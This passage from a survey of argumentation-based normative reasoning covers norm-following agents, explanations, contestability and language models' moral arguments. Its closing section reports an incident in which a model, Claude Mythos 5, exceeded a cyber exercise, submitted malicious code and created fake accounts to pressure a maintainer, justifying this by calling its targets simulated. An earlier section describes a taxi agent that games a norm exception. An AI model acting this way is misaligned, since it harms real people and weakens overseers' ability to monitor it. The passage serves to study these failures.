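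He also offers a more tolerant rule that keeps any action whose expected violations are within a margin δ of the lowest. With δ = 0.3, the agent could accept an expected 0.2 violations in exchange for a higher reward. But the margin applies to each decision separately, so the agent can use it again at the next step. To allow only one violation per journey, a designer would also have to make the agent count violations.

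Alcaraz tested both rules on a grid of 100 squares, where a taxi collects one of two passengers and drives to a building. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The taxi has to stop on the road to collect one passenger, while the other is at a parking place but collecting them scores five points less.

| Environment | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Every step costs time | Reward of 77, where 79 is the best possible without violations |
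| Taxi-B | Time costs nothing before the pickup, which earns its own reward | The best possible reward, 140.5, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | The speed limit sometimes applies despite an exception | The agent adapts to the change and complies |
| Taxi-D | There is a short cut across the pavement | The tolerant agent takes it, gaining reward at the cost of one violation |

In Taxi-A, the agent lost two points because it could not tell exactly when morning would end. In Taxi-C, a simulated human operator overrides the avatars. The operator can switch a known norm on or off after training but cannot add a new one, because the agent would not have learned to follow it. These results show that the agent can learn from the judge's signals in a small world. The experiments compare only two versions of the same agent, so they do not show whether arguments train the agent better than a hand-written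 list of violations would.

After training, the designers can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' arguments private and leaves the deployed taxi with only its two tables. If there is an accident, an investigator can reconnect the avatars and work out which norms applied and why. But those arguments only justify the signal the agent would have received in training, and the agent may not have learned the right behaviour from it. Alcaraz acknowledges that his system has no formal guarantees about behaviour.

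### Finding the arguments in data

Somebody also has to supply the avatars' arguments. A manufacturer may have staff for this, but a family probably does not. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, an algorithm that learns exceptions to a known norm from records of past behaviour.

In ARIA, each possible feature of a case, such as "high safety" in a data set about cars, is an argument. Another argument, the target, represents the decision to be predicted. ARIA starts with the target alone and searches through graphs by changing one attack at a time. To test a graph on a case, it keeps only the arguments that fit the case and predicts a positive decision if the target belongs to the grounded extension. The graph can also include a special argument that attacks the target, which lets a feature support the decision by attacking that argument. ARIA ranks graphs by how few wrong predictions they make,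 and breaks ties by how few attacks they contain.

The table compares three versions of ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. One version adds arguments from the absence of a feature, and another lets arguments support one another. The figures are percentages of correct predictions on unseen data, averaged over ten runs.

| Data set | SVM | ARIA | With absent features | With support |
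|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

Basic ARIA averages 91.5% accuracy, against 89.5% for the baseline, but this advantage depends on the heart disease data. Without them, ARIA averages 93.9% and the baseline 95.9%, a fairly small loss for a model that people can read as arguments.

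Alcaraz also applied ARIA to 200 decisions from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The basic version and the version with support both predicted 98.4% of the test decisions correctly. In one scenario, both versions reached the same decision, to spare the people who were crossing legally, even though this would hurt more people. The basic version gave two reasons, the legal crossing and the equal number of children on each side, while the version with support gave only the first. Predictive accuracy therefore does not show whether the reasons are faithful, meaning that they are the reasons people had for their decisions.

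None of these data sets contains norms with exceptions that a taxi must learn to follow. Alcaraz wrote the arguments for the taxi experiments by hand and evaluated ARIA separately, so the experiments do not show how an agent behaves when it trains on arguments that ARIA extracted.

### Agents that make a norm inapplicable

Despite the perfect score in Taxi-B, the agent exploited an exception to the speed limit. The taxi may speed if it is carrying a passenger in the evening, because it then counts as late. The agent learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger, so that it could drive fast without a violation. The reward is consistent with 45 points for the pickup and 100 for the delivery, minus half a point for each of nine fast steps. At the legal speed, the agent would have lost nine points on those steps, so it gained 4.5 points by waiting.

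*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) defines norm avoidance as following the formal rules while circumventing their purpose. Pac-Man can do something similar if a norm forbids eating ghosts but allows him to eat an orange one beside him in self-defence. He then has an incentive to move next to orange ghosts. Counting violations does not detect this behaviour, because the exception does apply.

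To defeat the exception, a stakeholder could add an argument that the taxi is late only because it chose to wait. This works if someone foresees the trick and the facts record what the taxi did earlier. Alcaraz considers relying on such foresight unrealistic and proposes changing how the agent chooses.

His definition excuses non-compliance with a defeated norm in two circumstances. In the first, something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. In the second, the agent defeated the norm while properly pursuing a goal it could not reach otherwise. The printed definition requires both circumstances to hold, but either is enough in the test cases.

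To apply this idea, the agent also learns to predict when norms will be defeated. It is responsible for a norm's defeat if another available action would have made that defeat less likely. The three remedies all minimize violations first and differ in what comes next:

- *Lex* minimizes non-compliance with norms whose defeat the agent is responsible for, then maximizes reward.
- *Lex-C* adds two steps before reward: reach as many goals as possible, then prefer the most compliant way of reaching them.
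- *Lex-O* works like Lex-C but excuses the agent if it defeated a norm while properly pursuing another goal.

Alcaraz tried them on six small cases. When a method could not choose between several paths, he recorded the worst one.

| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
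| An obstacle blocks the road, and there is a detour | Take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| A home may buy extra energy if it uses too little from a shared pool | Use the right amount and buy none | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The home uses less because it shares energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed if it is late, and waiting brings more passengers | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
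| The same tram is at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a separate goal | Wait, then shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O gets all six right, but unlike Lex, it needs the designer to specify which states achieve which goals. The six environments are also deterministic and much smaller than the taxi grid. Alcaraz notes that no existing method guarantees that norm avoidance will not occur.

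In both tram cases, the tram can wait to pick up more passengers, but whether it may do so depends on the list of goals. In the first, waiting only increases its reward, so it should leave on time. In the second, the designer has made serving those passengers a goal, so it may wait, although it should still make up the delay without speeding. The agent can't work out from its rewards whether extra passengers are a good enough reason to be late, so the tram company has to decide that before training starts.

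## How an argument explains a decision, and how that differs from justifying it

A justification consists of the reasons that support a decision and survive the objections to it, while an explanation is an account of why a system actually made the decision. The taxi that waited until evening could justify its speed because the limit did not apply to late taxis, but the explanation for its waiting is that it earned more points that way. Hulstijn and van der Torre (2023) point out in *What should I do and why?* that people affected by a system's decision can demand either one, typically in a dialogue.

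The cause of a decision may not be a reason for it, even when a good reason exists. Suppose the car behind the stopped van crosses the lane marking because glare hides the marking from its camera. An exception to the ban on crossing applies, since the van is blocking the lane and nothing is coming. But the car does not use that exception, because it has not detected any ban. It crosses because of the glare, which is not a reason to cross a marking.

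A passenger who asks whether the car was right to cross wants the justification. An auditor needs the explanation, because it helps predict what the car will do elsewhere. For example, a car that misses markings in glare will also miss those at a blind bend. A court may need the justification to decide whether the manoeuvre was lawful and the explanation to decide whether the maker sold a defective car. If someone asks for the explanation and the maker gives only the justification, the fault in the camera stays hidden.

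### Reading an explanation off a graph

When a system decides by computing an extension, its argumentation framework contains the explanation along with much that is irrelevant. It is no help to learn that an argument was accepted because it belongs to an extension. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, therefore keep only the arguments that could affect the one in question. An argument defends another if it attacks one of its attackers, either directly or through a longer chain of attacks. They then define two basic explanations:

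- If an extension contains an argument, the explanation is the set of all members of the extension that defend it.
- If an extension does not contain an argument, the explanation is the set of all its direct and indirect attackers that the extension does not attack.

One of their examples has five arguments, which can be about the car:

- A: the car should cross the marking, because a stopped van blocks the lane.
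- B: the van hides the road beyond it, so a blocked lane is not enough reason to cross.
- C: the radar reaches past the van and detects nothing, so the hidden view does not matter.
- D: the van's driver is waving the car past, so the hidden view does not matter.
- E: the driver is waving to somebody on the pavement.

Argument B attacks argument A. C and D both attack B, and D and E attack each other. The grounded extension is {A, C}, and the preferred extensions are {A, C, D} and {A, C, E}. Under either semantics, the car should cross, but there are several ways to explain why.

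| Explanation of A | Result |
|---|---|
| Full, grounded semantics | {C} |
| Full, preferred semantics | {C, D} in one extension, {C} in the other |
| Minimal | {C} |
| Smallest sufficient sets | {C} and {D} |
| Necessary arguments | none |
| Contrastive ("why A rather than B?"), grounded semantics | {C} |

A set is *sufficient* for A if it is conflict-free and defends both A and its own members against every attacker. {D} is sufficient because D attacks both B and E. An argument is *necessary* for A if it defends or attacks A, directly or indirectly, and belongs to every admissible set that contains A. Here no argument is necessary, because {A, C} and {A, D} are both admissible.

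This result is misleading for a car that uses grounded semantics. Without the radar, the grounded extension would be empty and the car would wait, whereas it would still cross without the driver's wave. The radar therefore made the difference, even though C does not count as necessary. The wave was a possible reason but played no part. Borg and Bex start from the idea that an explanation identifies a cause without which the result would not have occurred, where "cause" means an influence inside the model. To follow that idea, a designer should remove each argument in turn and check whether the decision changes under the semantics the car uses.

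A *dispute tree* presents the same material as a debate. The accepted argument is at the top, with all its attackers below it and one reply below each attacker. In this case the tree can be a single line, A, B, C, which ends because nothing attacks C. If the defender of A answers B with D instead, the opponent replies with E, and the defender can only repeat D. The rules for grounded semantics forbid the defender to repeat an argument in the same line of debate, so this defence fails. The rules for preferred semantics allow the repetition.

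### Why this rather than that

Definitions like these can produce an explanation that is correct but does not answer the question someone had in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complains that researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences and drew four conclusions:

- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, which he calls the *foil*.
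- Explanations are selected. People pick one or two causes out of many, and their biases affect the choice.
- Causes explain better than probabilities do.
- Explanations are social. They transfer knowledge in a conversation, and the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to believe.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a simple example of a contrast. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer to why he drank anything, but a bad answer to why he did not drink the tea.

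Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, define a contrastive explanation as what two basic explanations have in common, one of why an argument is accepted and one of why the foil is not. For the car under grounded semantics, C explains why A is accepted. C and D explain why B is not, since both attack B and the extension attacks neither. C is common to both, so the contrastive explanation is that the car should cross rather than worry about the hidden road because the radar detects nothing there.

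The choice of foil matters more in their other example, which they adapt from a system that helps the Netherlands Police identify fraudulent webshops. A customer complained about a shop with a suspicious web address but then withdrew the complaint. Under the system's rules, a withdrawal does not count if the police already know the owner, as they do here. The shop was also registered with the chamber of commerce, but that registration was recently retracted.

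The full explanation for calling the shop fraudulent contains both points. If the owner asks why the police did not drop the case when the customer withdrew the complaint, the contrastive explanation contains only the point about the owner. If the owner asks why the registration did not clear the shop, the explanation contains only the point about the registration.

However, only one of the four preferred extensions in this example contains the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent, and the grounded extension does not. The explanations therefore show how someone could defend the conclusion, but not why the police should prefer it to the alternatives. To explain an actual decision, the system would also have to report what made it choose that extension.

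People who ask for an explanation often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Borg and Bex note that an argumentation framework can help identify the foil because it records which arguments conflict with the accepted one. This works only for alternatives that somebody has entered into the framework. For example, a passenger who wonders why the car did not sound its horn will find no answer in the five arguments about the van. Yu and Lu similarly say that designers should explain why a car rejects the alternatives as well as why it acts as it does.

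### Why must I do this?

A question about a duty differs from a question about a decision. If a driver asks why she must not park here, the facts and norms that create the duty both explain and justify it. If a robot gave her the order, an auditor may want to know what led the robot to give it, but she can understand her duty without knowing anything about the robot.

In a dialogue model by van Berkel and Straßer (2024), in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, a person asks a robot why she must do one thing despite an apparent duty to do another. The explanation succeeds if four conditions hold:

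- The robot gives an argument for the duty and answers every objection to it.
- The person gives an argument for the other duty and shows that the two arguments are incompatible.
- The robot defeats her argument and answers every objection to that reply.
- The robot's own answers are compatible with one another.

They apply this to Chisholm's example, with Billie in place of Jones. Billie is not going to help her neighbours, and the robot tells her that she must not announce a visit. She asks why she must not, given that she has a duty to announce it. The robot replies that she is not going, and that someone who does not go must not say she is coming. It then asks what her duty to announce the visit is based on.

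Billie answers that she ought to help, and that if she helps, she ought to tell the neighbours. She also shows that the two duties conflict. The robot replies that duties must now be consistent with the fact that she is not going, so the norm to help does not apply. Her argument for telling the neighbours depends on that norm, so it fails. She can also use her two norms to attack the robot's first argument, but the same reply defeats this attack.

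Van Berkel and Straßer prove that the robot can always give such a short reply if its argument belongs to the grounded extension. For every objection, there is then an argument that defeats it using only the facts and the requirement that duties be consistent with them. The robot never has to defend its reply, so the conversation stays short.

Like Gupta and colleagues' program, the reply does not distinguish a broken duty from an exception. Van Berkel and Straßer list this as an open problem. Another open problem arises when a person sees a conflict between duties where there is none, because the robot cannot yet explain to her that she can fulfil both.

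Other researchers use different logics for such questions. In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni uses legal examples to test a framework for questions such as "Why does this norm apply?" In *Stable Normative Explanations*, Governatori and colleagues look for explanations of a duty that remain correct when someone adds new facts. "You must stay in your lane because of the marking" is not stable, since a police officer may be waving the car across it. Adding that no officer is present makes the explanation more stable but also longer, which conflicts with Miller's finding that people expect only one or two causes.

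### Arguments laid over an opaque model

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the decision. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* that if a system uses arguments to decide, explanations drawn from those arguments are faithful by definition. They propose systems that show a doctor several options with the evidence for and against each. They cite studies in which people who received a single recommendation with an explanation either relied on it too much or dismissed it without enough thought.

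In their example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Each argument has an initial weight between 0 and 1, and a formula adjusts it according to the strength of its supporters and attackers. If every initial weight is 0.5, antivirals and antibiotics both have a final strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator has 0.31. High fever, cough and a positive PCR test contribute most to the score for antivirals. This explanation is faithful to the calculation, but it does not explain the initial weights, which in this case are only a neutral default. If a person or a language model supplied the arguments, it also does not explain why those arguments were supplied.

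A neural network does not come with arguments, so a designer has to construct them. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends a method for complex engineering models. A simpler model, called a surrogate, predicts what the complex one would do, and an argumentation layer reconstructs the reasoning. The survey calls the resulting explanations faithful, but this claim needs evidence that the surrogate matches the original and that the layer matches the surrogate. If each match holds in 95% of cases, the layer could be wrong about the original in up to 10%.

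Even perfect agreement would not be enough. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, describe a model that decides on loans by three rules:

- Someone who has a job and has taken no career breaks is continuously employed.
- Someone who is continuously employed gets a loan.
- Someone who is not continuously employed does not get a loan.

Suppose an argumentation layer's only rule is that people get a loan if and only if they have a job and no career breaks. Its decisions match the model's for every applicant, but it leaves out the step about continuous employment. A parent who was refused a loan might want to dispute that step by arguing that parental leave does not interrupt employment.

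Leofante and colleagues therefore consider it important that explanations follow the steps inside the model when people dispute how it reached its result. They cite DAX and SpArX, two methods that use arguments to do this for neural networks. If each argument corresponds to a neuron, the explanation may be faithful, but an applicant cannot dispute a neuron as she could dispute a rule about parental leave. Grouping neurons under a readable label makes the explanation easier to discuss, but then someone has to check that the label fits.

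### Contesting a decision

The European Union's data protection regulation gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions. Leofante and colleagues argue that contesting a decision requires more than an explanation. The person needs grounds for an objection, the two sides need a way to interact, and the system must be able to correct itself if the objection succeeds.

In the loan example, people can contest different things. An applicant whose employer encouraged her to take career breaks for training can contest the refusal itself and offer that encouragement as evidence. A parent can contest the way the model applied the rule about career breaks to him. A regulator can contest that rule for all applicants. The parent and the regulator need an explanation first, so that they know which rule to object to. The parent also needs the explanation to be faithful, or he may object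 to a rule that had nothing to do with the refusal.

Many existing methods instead list changes that would reverse the decision. The parent might learn that he would have got the loan if he had taken no career breaks. Leofante and colleagues object that such advice doesn't allow for the possibility that the decision was wrong. It gives him a limited explanation of the refusal but no way to ask whether the refusal was justified.

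Argumentation suits this purpose because an objection is another argument. The parent's claim that parental leave should not count undercuts the first rule, and the bank can recompute the extension to see whether the refusal still stands. If the bank accepts the objection, it can add the exception for later applicants.

This correction works only if the argumentation framework makes the decision. If the framework only explains the decisions of a neural network, adding an exception to it changes the explanation but not the refusals. The bank would also have to retrain the network or let the framework overrule it.

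### Whether people can follow the arguments

A framework with hundreds of arguments may be no easier to understand than the model it is supposed to explain. The usual reply is that a person who asks about one conclusion needs to read only the arguments that defend it, or the smallest sufficient set. Borg and Bex give an algorithm that finds the relevant arguments in polynomial time once the extensions are known, so size is not a serious obstacle for the computer.

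This reply suits someone with a specific question, such as the passenger or the parent. It helps an auditor less, because she has to judge the system as a whole and may not know what to ask. A short explanation can also be the wrong one. In the van example, {D} is as small as {C} and also sufficient, but a car that uses grounded semantics did not rely on the driver's wave.

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) examines how eight specialists in neurology and epilepsy from two hospitals responded to such explanations. They filled in a questionnaire based on real patient cases and then had a debriefing. The study looked at how much confidence they placed in the explanations and how these differed from the ones they would give themselves. A sample of eight can reveal what bothers specialists about an explanation, but it is too small to estimate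 how common a reaction is.

Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, tested a much larger group, 1,048 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, on a chain of only three arguments. Some participants read these:

- A: it is not going to rain today.
- B: there are clouds, so it will rain.
- C: those are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain.

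The others read about natural and laboratory-made water, a topic meant to trigger a bias towards natural things. Some participants in each group also saw the arguments as a graph. Everyone rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 5.

C defeats B and so reinstates A. Petrović and colleagues therefore counted a response as correct if it rated A above B, and C at least as high as A. Only 10.3% to 16.5% of participants in each group gave such a response. Random ratings would meet this criterion 16% of the time, since 20 of the 125 possible combinations do. Neither the graph nor the topic made a significant difference.

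Between 44.4% and 69.8% of participants did, however, follow another principle, that an argument nothing attacks is stronger than one under attack, so their answers were not random. In the group that read about rain without a graph, the average ratings were 4.14 for C, 3.16 for B and 2.30 for A. People recognized that C was strong, but they did not rate A higher because of it.

Petrović and colleagues suggest that A may have scored badly because it is a claim with no reason behind it. They also mention an earlier study in which a graph did help, after participants completed a tutorial and several practice tasks. In their own study, each person saw only one set of arguments, all at once, and a technical error made the groups very unequal in size. The results may therefore not carry over to longer conversations, where a person raises an objection and then hears the answer.

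Still, a designer should not expect people to work out that defeating an objection restores the original argument. The car could tell its passenger, "I crossed because the van was blocking the lane. The van hid the road, but the radar showed that nothing was coming." This gives her the reason for crossing, the objection and the answer to it, so she does not need to see a graph.

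## Whether the moral arguments of language models are their reasons

A language model can answer the passenger behind the van in fluent prose, and no designer has to write its arguments first. It can cite the blocked lane and the clear radar, and reply to each objection she raises. But a system that can argue for anything may also argue for a choice it made on other grounds. Three tests help to decide whether a model's argument is its reason:

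- *Production.* Does the argument produce the choice? This is the test of faithfulness.
- *Defence.* Does the argument survive objections?
- *Conduct.* When the model acts, does it do what the argument supports?

Passing one test does not imply passing the others. A barrister's case for a client may survive every objection even though she makes it for the fee. A person may sincerely act on an argument that fails at the first question, or argue well for keeping a promise and then break it.

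### Whether the argument produces the choice

What a model writes before its verdict affects the verdict. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) asked 12 open models to make moral judgements about scenarios from four data sets. In every model family, average accuracy was higher when the model wrote out its reasoning before judging than when it gave only a verdict. The prompts that raised accuracy most were among those that also told the model to reason from first principles, or gave it a list of values and an ethical theory.

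This does not show that the considerations in the text led to the verdict. One could check directly by changing a fact that the argument relies on and seeing whether the verdict changes. If a model's stated reason for withholding a diagnosis is that the patient asked for privacy, its answer should change when he made no such request.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, then justify the verdict to the user. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) compared the reasoning with the justification for 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the main argument scheme, or standard pattern of argument, in each text. In the eight models whose reasoning could be compared, the two texts followed the same scheme in only 58% to 80% of dilemmas. Most texts argued from values to an action, much as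 in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications, so someone who reads only the justifications will overestimate how often the models reason from consequences.

Some of these differences may come from the labels, since a single judge model assigned all of them and one text can fit several schemes. For example, "Crossing keeps the traffic moving" cites a consequence of crossing and also a value it promotes, mobility. Even matching schemes would not prove that the reasoning produced the verdict, because both texts could be rationalizations. Outsiders also can't always compare the two texts. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning of GPT-5.4, the ninth model in the study, and the researchers had only the provider's summary of the reasoning for two others.

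Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and collected more than 600 answers. A judge model sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. Half of adults reason at stage 4, where people appeal to rules and social order. The models' average stage hardly varied between dilemmas or prompts. In several mid-sized models, the choice seemed to belong to a lower stage than the justification for it.

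That mismatch is not good evidence, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Someone may think he should not steal it out of fear of prison or out of respect for a universal principle, and the choice alone does not show which. The uniform stages are also weak evidence that models ignore the details of a dilemma, since one stage 6 answer may appeal to the value of life and another to honesty. A further problem, which Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, is that the highest stages resemble what training rewards. The study shows that models write about very different dilemmas in the same elevated style, but it does not establish what produces their choices.

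### Whether the argument survives objections

Henselmans and colleagues also tested how well models defend what they write. After identifying the scheme of an argument, the judge model put that scheme's critical questions, adapted to the dilemma, to the model being tested. Two judge models then rated whether the answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The ratings concerned only the quality of the defence, so a model could defend any verdict.

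Of the rated defences, 18.2% failed on at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, and together they accounted for two thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0% of cases, and the other six models in 3.3% to 12.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were also the judges, but GPT-5.4 rated Claude's defences about as harshly as Claude did.

The models rarely contradicted themselves or gave irrelevant answers. More often, when questioned, they qualified a claim until it no longer supported the verdict well enough. Such a qualification can be correct. Suppose a model says that the care robot should report the nurse who missed a dose. When asked whether she might have had an excuse, it replies that the robot should report her only if she had none. That is the right answer if the rules are defeasible. Henselmans and colleagues agree that a concession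 can be legitimate, especially when made to a person who can accept or reject it, and acknowledge that their ratings do not separate justified concessions from evasions. If the model still gives no verdict after being told that the nurse had no excuse, it was being evasive.

Critical questions may not reveal that an argument has left something out. An earlier benchmark, MoReBench, checks for such omissions against philosophers' lists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. Strong models' answers met only about 60% to 75% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers wrote lists while the models wrote essays. When three leading models wrote lists for 100 of the cases, their lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Even the lists from a small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81.2%, although its essays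 scored only 54.4%. Models therefore seem able to identify many considerations that they leave out of their essays.

Zhu and Lazar also had two models rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. This raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. More general criteria are easier to meet, so the increase alone does not show that the new criteria test moral reasoning better. Zhu and Lazar leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

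An opponent can also attack the steps of an argument. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on inferences about obligation and permission. The table shows how GPT-4o, the best of them, performed without worked examples.

| Inference | Expected answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| You must do it, so you may do it | valid | 57% |
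| You may not do it, so it is not the case that you must | valid | 100% |
| You may not do it, so you must refrain | valid | 72% |
| You must post the letter, so you must post it or burn it | invalid | 40% |

The inferences in the first two rows are logically equivalent, so a system that consistently applied a rule of deontic logic would do equally well on both. Part of the difference comes from the wording. Some questions expressed permission as "you can choose to", and GPT-4o replied that a duty to look after your health leaves you no choice, which is a sensible reading of the English. The last row is Ross's paradox, an inference that is valid in standard deontic logic but that most people reject. The benchmark treats it as invalid, so whether GPT-4o made a mistake there depends on which logic one prefers.

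A clearer mistake was to infer that a duty is absent because one ground for it is absent. For example, if first-year students must submit an assignment and Mia is not a first-year student, another rule may still require her to submit it. A care robot that reasoned this way could drop a duty that another norm supports. The models are two years old, so their scores can't be used to judge current ones, but pairs of equivalent questions remain a good test of whether a model applies a rule consistently.

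A model often has to derive a rule from a value before it can apply the rule. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) makes this a separate step in its framework for artificial moral assistants, systems that help people deliberate instead of deciding for them. The assistant first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then checks the consequences of each action against the precept. In one example, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor to help him die. The value of sanctity yields the precept that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life, and helping the patient die contradicts that precept.

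The second step is deductive. Galatolo and colleagues call the first abductive, because the assistant looks for a precept that would honour the value if followed. They tested open models that had no separate reasoning stage. The best, Qwen 2.5-32B, scored 62 out of 100 overall. When it generated the reasoning itself, 70% of its derivations of precepts (the first step) passed, compared with 97% of its checks of consequences (the second). These figures are rough, because the trained classifier that marked them was right in only 75% of test cases for either step. Still, people are likely to object to the first step. For example, someone who shares the value of sanctity may think that it requires respect for a dying person's wishes.

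### Training a model to argue better

If good judgement depends on good arguments, rewarding good arguments should improve judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this on a small model, Gemma-4 4B. The model argued 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each from five ethical perspectives. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared every pair in both orders, and received a reward based on which answers won. They also tested the untrained model with four selected examples in the prompt.

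| Behaviour on other tests | Before | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options. The model also wrote "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer indirect answers. But its judgement did not improve. Its verdicts favoured the narrator about as often as before, and it accepted the user's framing more often and did slightly worse at understanding fables.

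A likelier explanation is that the reward contained no independent check on premises. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the most readily available premise, which is the one in the user's question. If a user describes a colleague as lazy, a well-constructed argument can start from his laziness and leave out the possibility that he is ill. Poor judgment of arguments does not seem to be the cause, because the untrained model agreed with human raters in 78.5% of the pairs of human-written arguments for which it gave the same answer in both orders. The researchers trained only one size of model, and only once in each configuration, so larger models may respond differently.

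### Whether conduct follows the argument

These studies all examine what models write about cases put to them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a gap between what a model says and what it does. AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in the most serious case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

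Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results.

The model's reasoning has the form of a chain of three arguments. The first is that attacking would help to complete the exercise, the second is the objection that this would harm real people, and the third is the reply that the people are simulated. If the model set the objection aside because of this reply, it should not attack when it accepts that the people are real. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it often attacked even then. It may have judged the situation differently in the middle of the task,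 but its invalid justifications also suggest that it wrote the reply to justify the attack.

The gap between the model's answers and its actions has at least two possible explanations. The model may judge that an attack is harmful and attack anyway, which resembles weakness of will. Or it may not consider the question while it is busy with a long task, just as the nurse does not think about the dose while writing up her notes. In the second case, it might help to ask the model before each risky action whether the action is harmful, and to block it if the model answers yes. This would not help if the model changed its answer whenever a yes would block the action. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could also make models harder to monitor. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation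 as a simulation.

### Letting a formal semantics decide

Another response is to let the model supply arguments but not the verdict. In an argumentative language model, the model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a formal semantics determines which of them to accept. The ArgRE agents that negotiate software requirements already divide the work in roughly this way. This approach also avoids much of the effort of writing formal rules by hand.

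Suppose a patient's daughter asks a hospital's assistant for her father's diagnosis. The language model supplies three arguments:

- A: the assistant should tell her, because she looks after him and needs to know what to watch for.
- B: he asked the staff to keep the diagnosis private, so her need is not a sufficient reason.
- C: he has since signed a form that gives her access to his records, so his request no longer applies.

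C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the grounded extension is {A, C}, and the assistant should tell her. Without C, the extension would be {B}, and the assistant should not tell her.

This arrangement has three advantages over asking the model for a verdict. The verdict is traceable, because anyone can see that it depends on the form. It is also consistent, because the same arguments and attacks always give the same result, regardless of their order or how well the model phrases them. Finally, the father can contest it. If he points out that the form covers only his appointments, he adds a fourth argument, D, which attacks C. Because the framework makes the decision, his objection changes the decision itself. The extension becomes {B, D}, and the assistant keeps the diagnosis private.

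The semantics does not check whether the premises are true. If the model invented the form, C is still unattacked and the assistant reveals the diagnosis. A designer could require the records system to confirm that the form exists before C enters the framework. Language models can also misunderstand what a document permits even when they report its contents correctly, so somebody may have to read the form too.

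The semantics also does not supply missing arguments. If nobody enters D, the assistant relies on a form that does not cover the case. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest how often a model might miss something. They chose 100 cases in which the philosophers seemed to have listed the most points that the models had missed, and compared the lists of 11 models with the philosophers' lists. On average, a model's list lacked about two of the philosophers' points and contained about five that the philosophers had not listed. A model can therefore contribute many arguments, but people should be able to add more.

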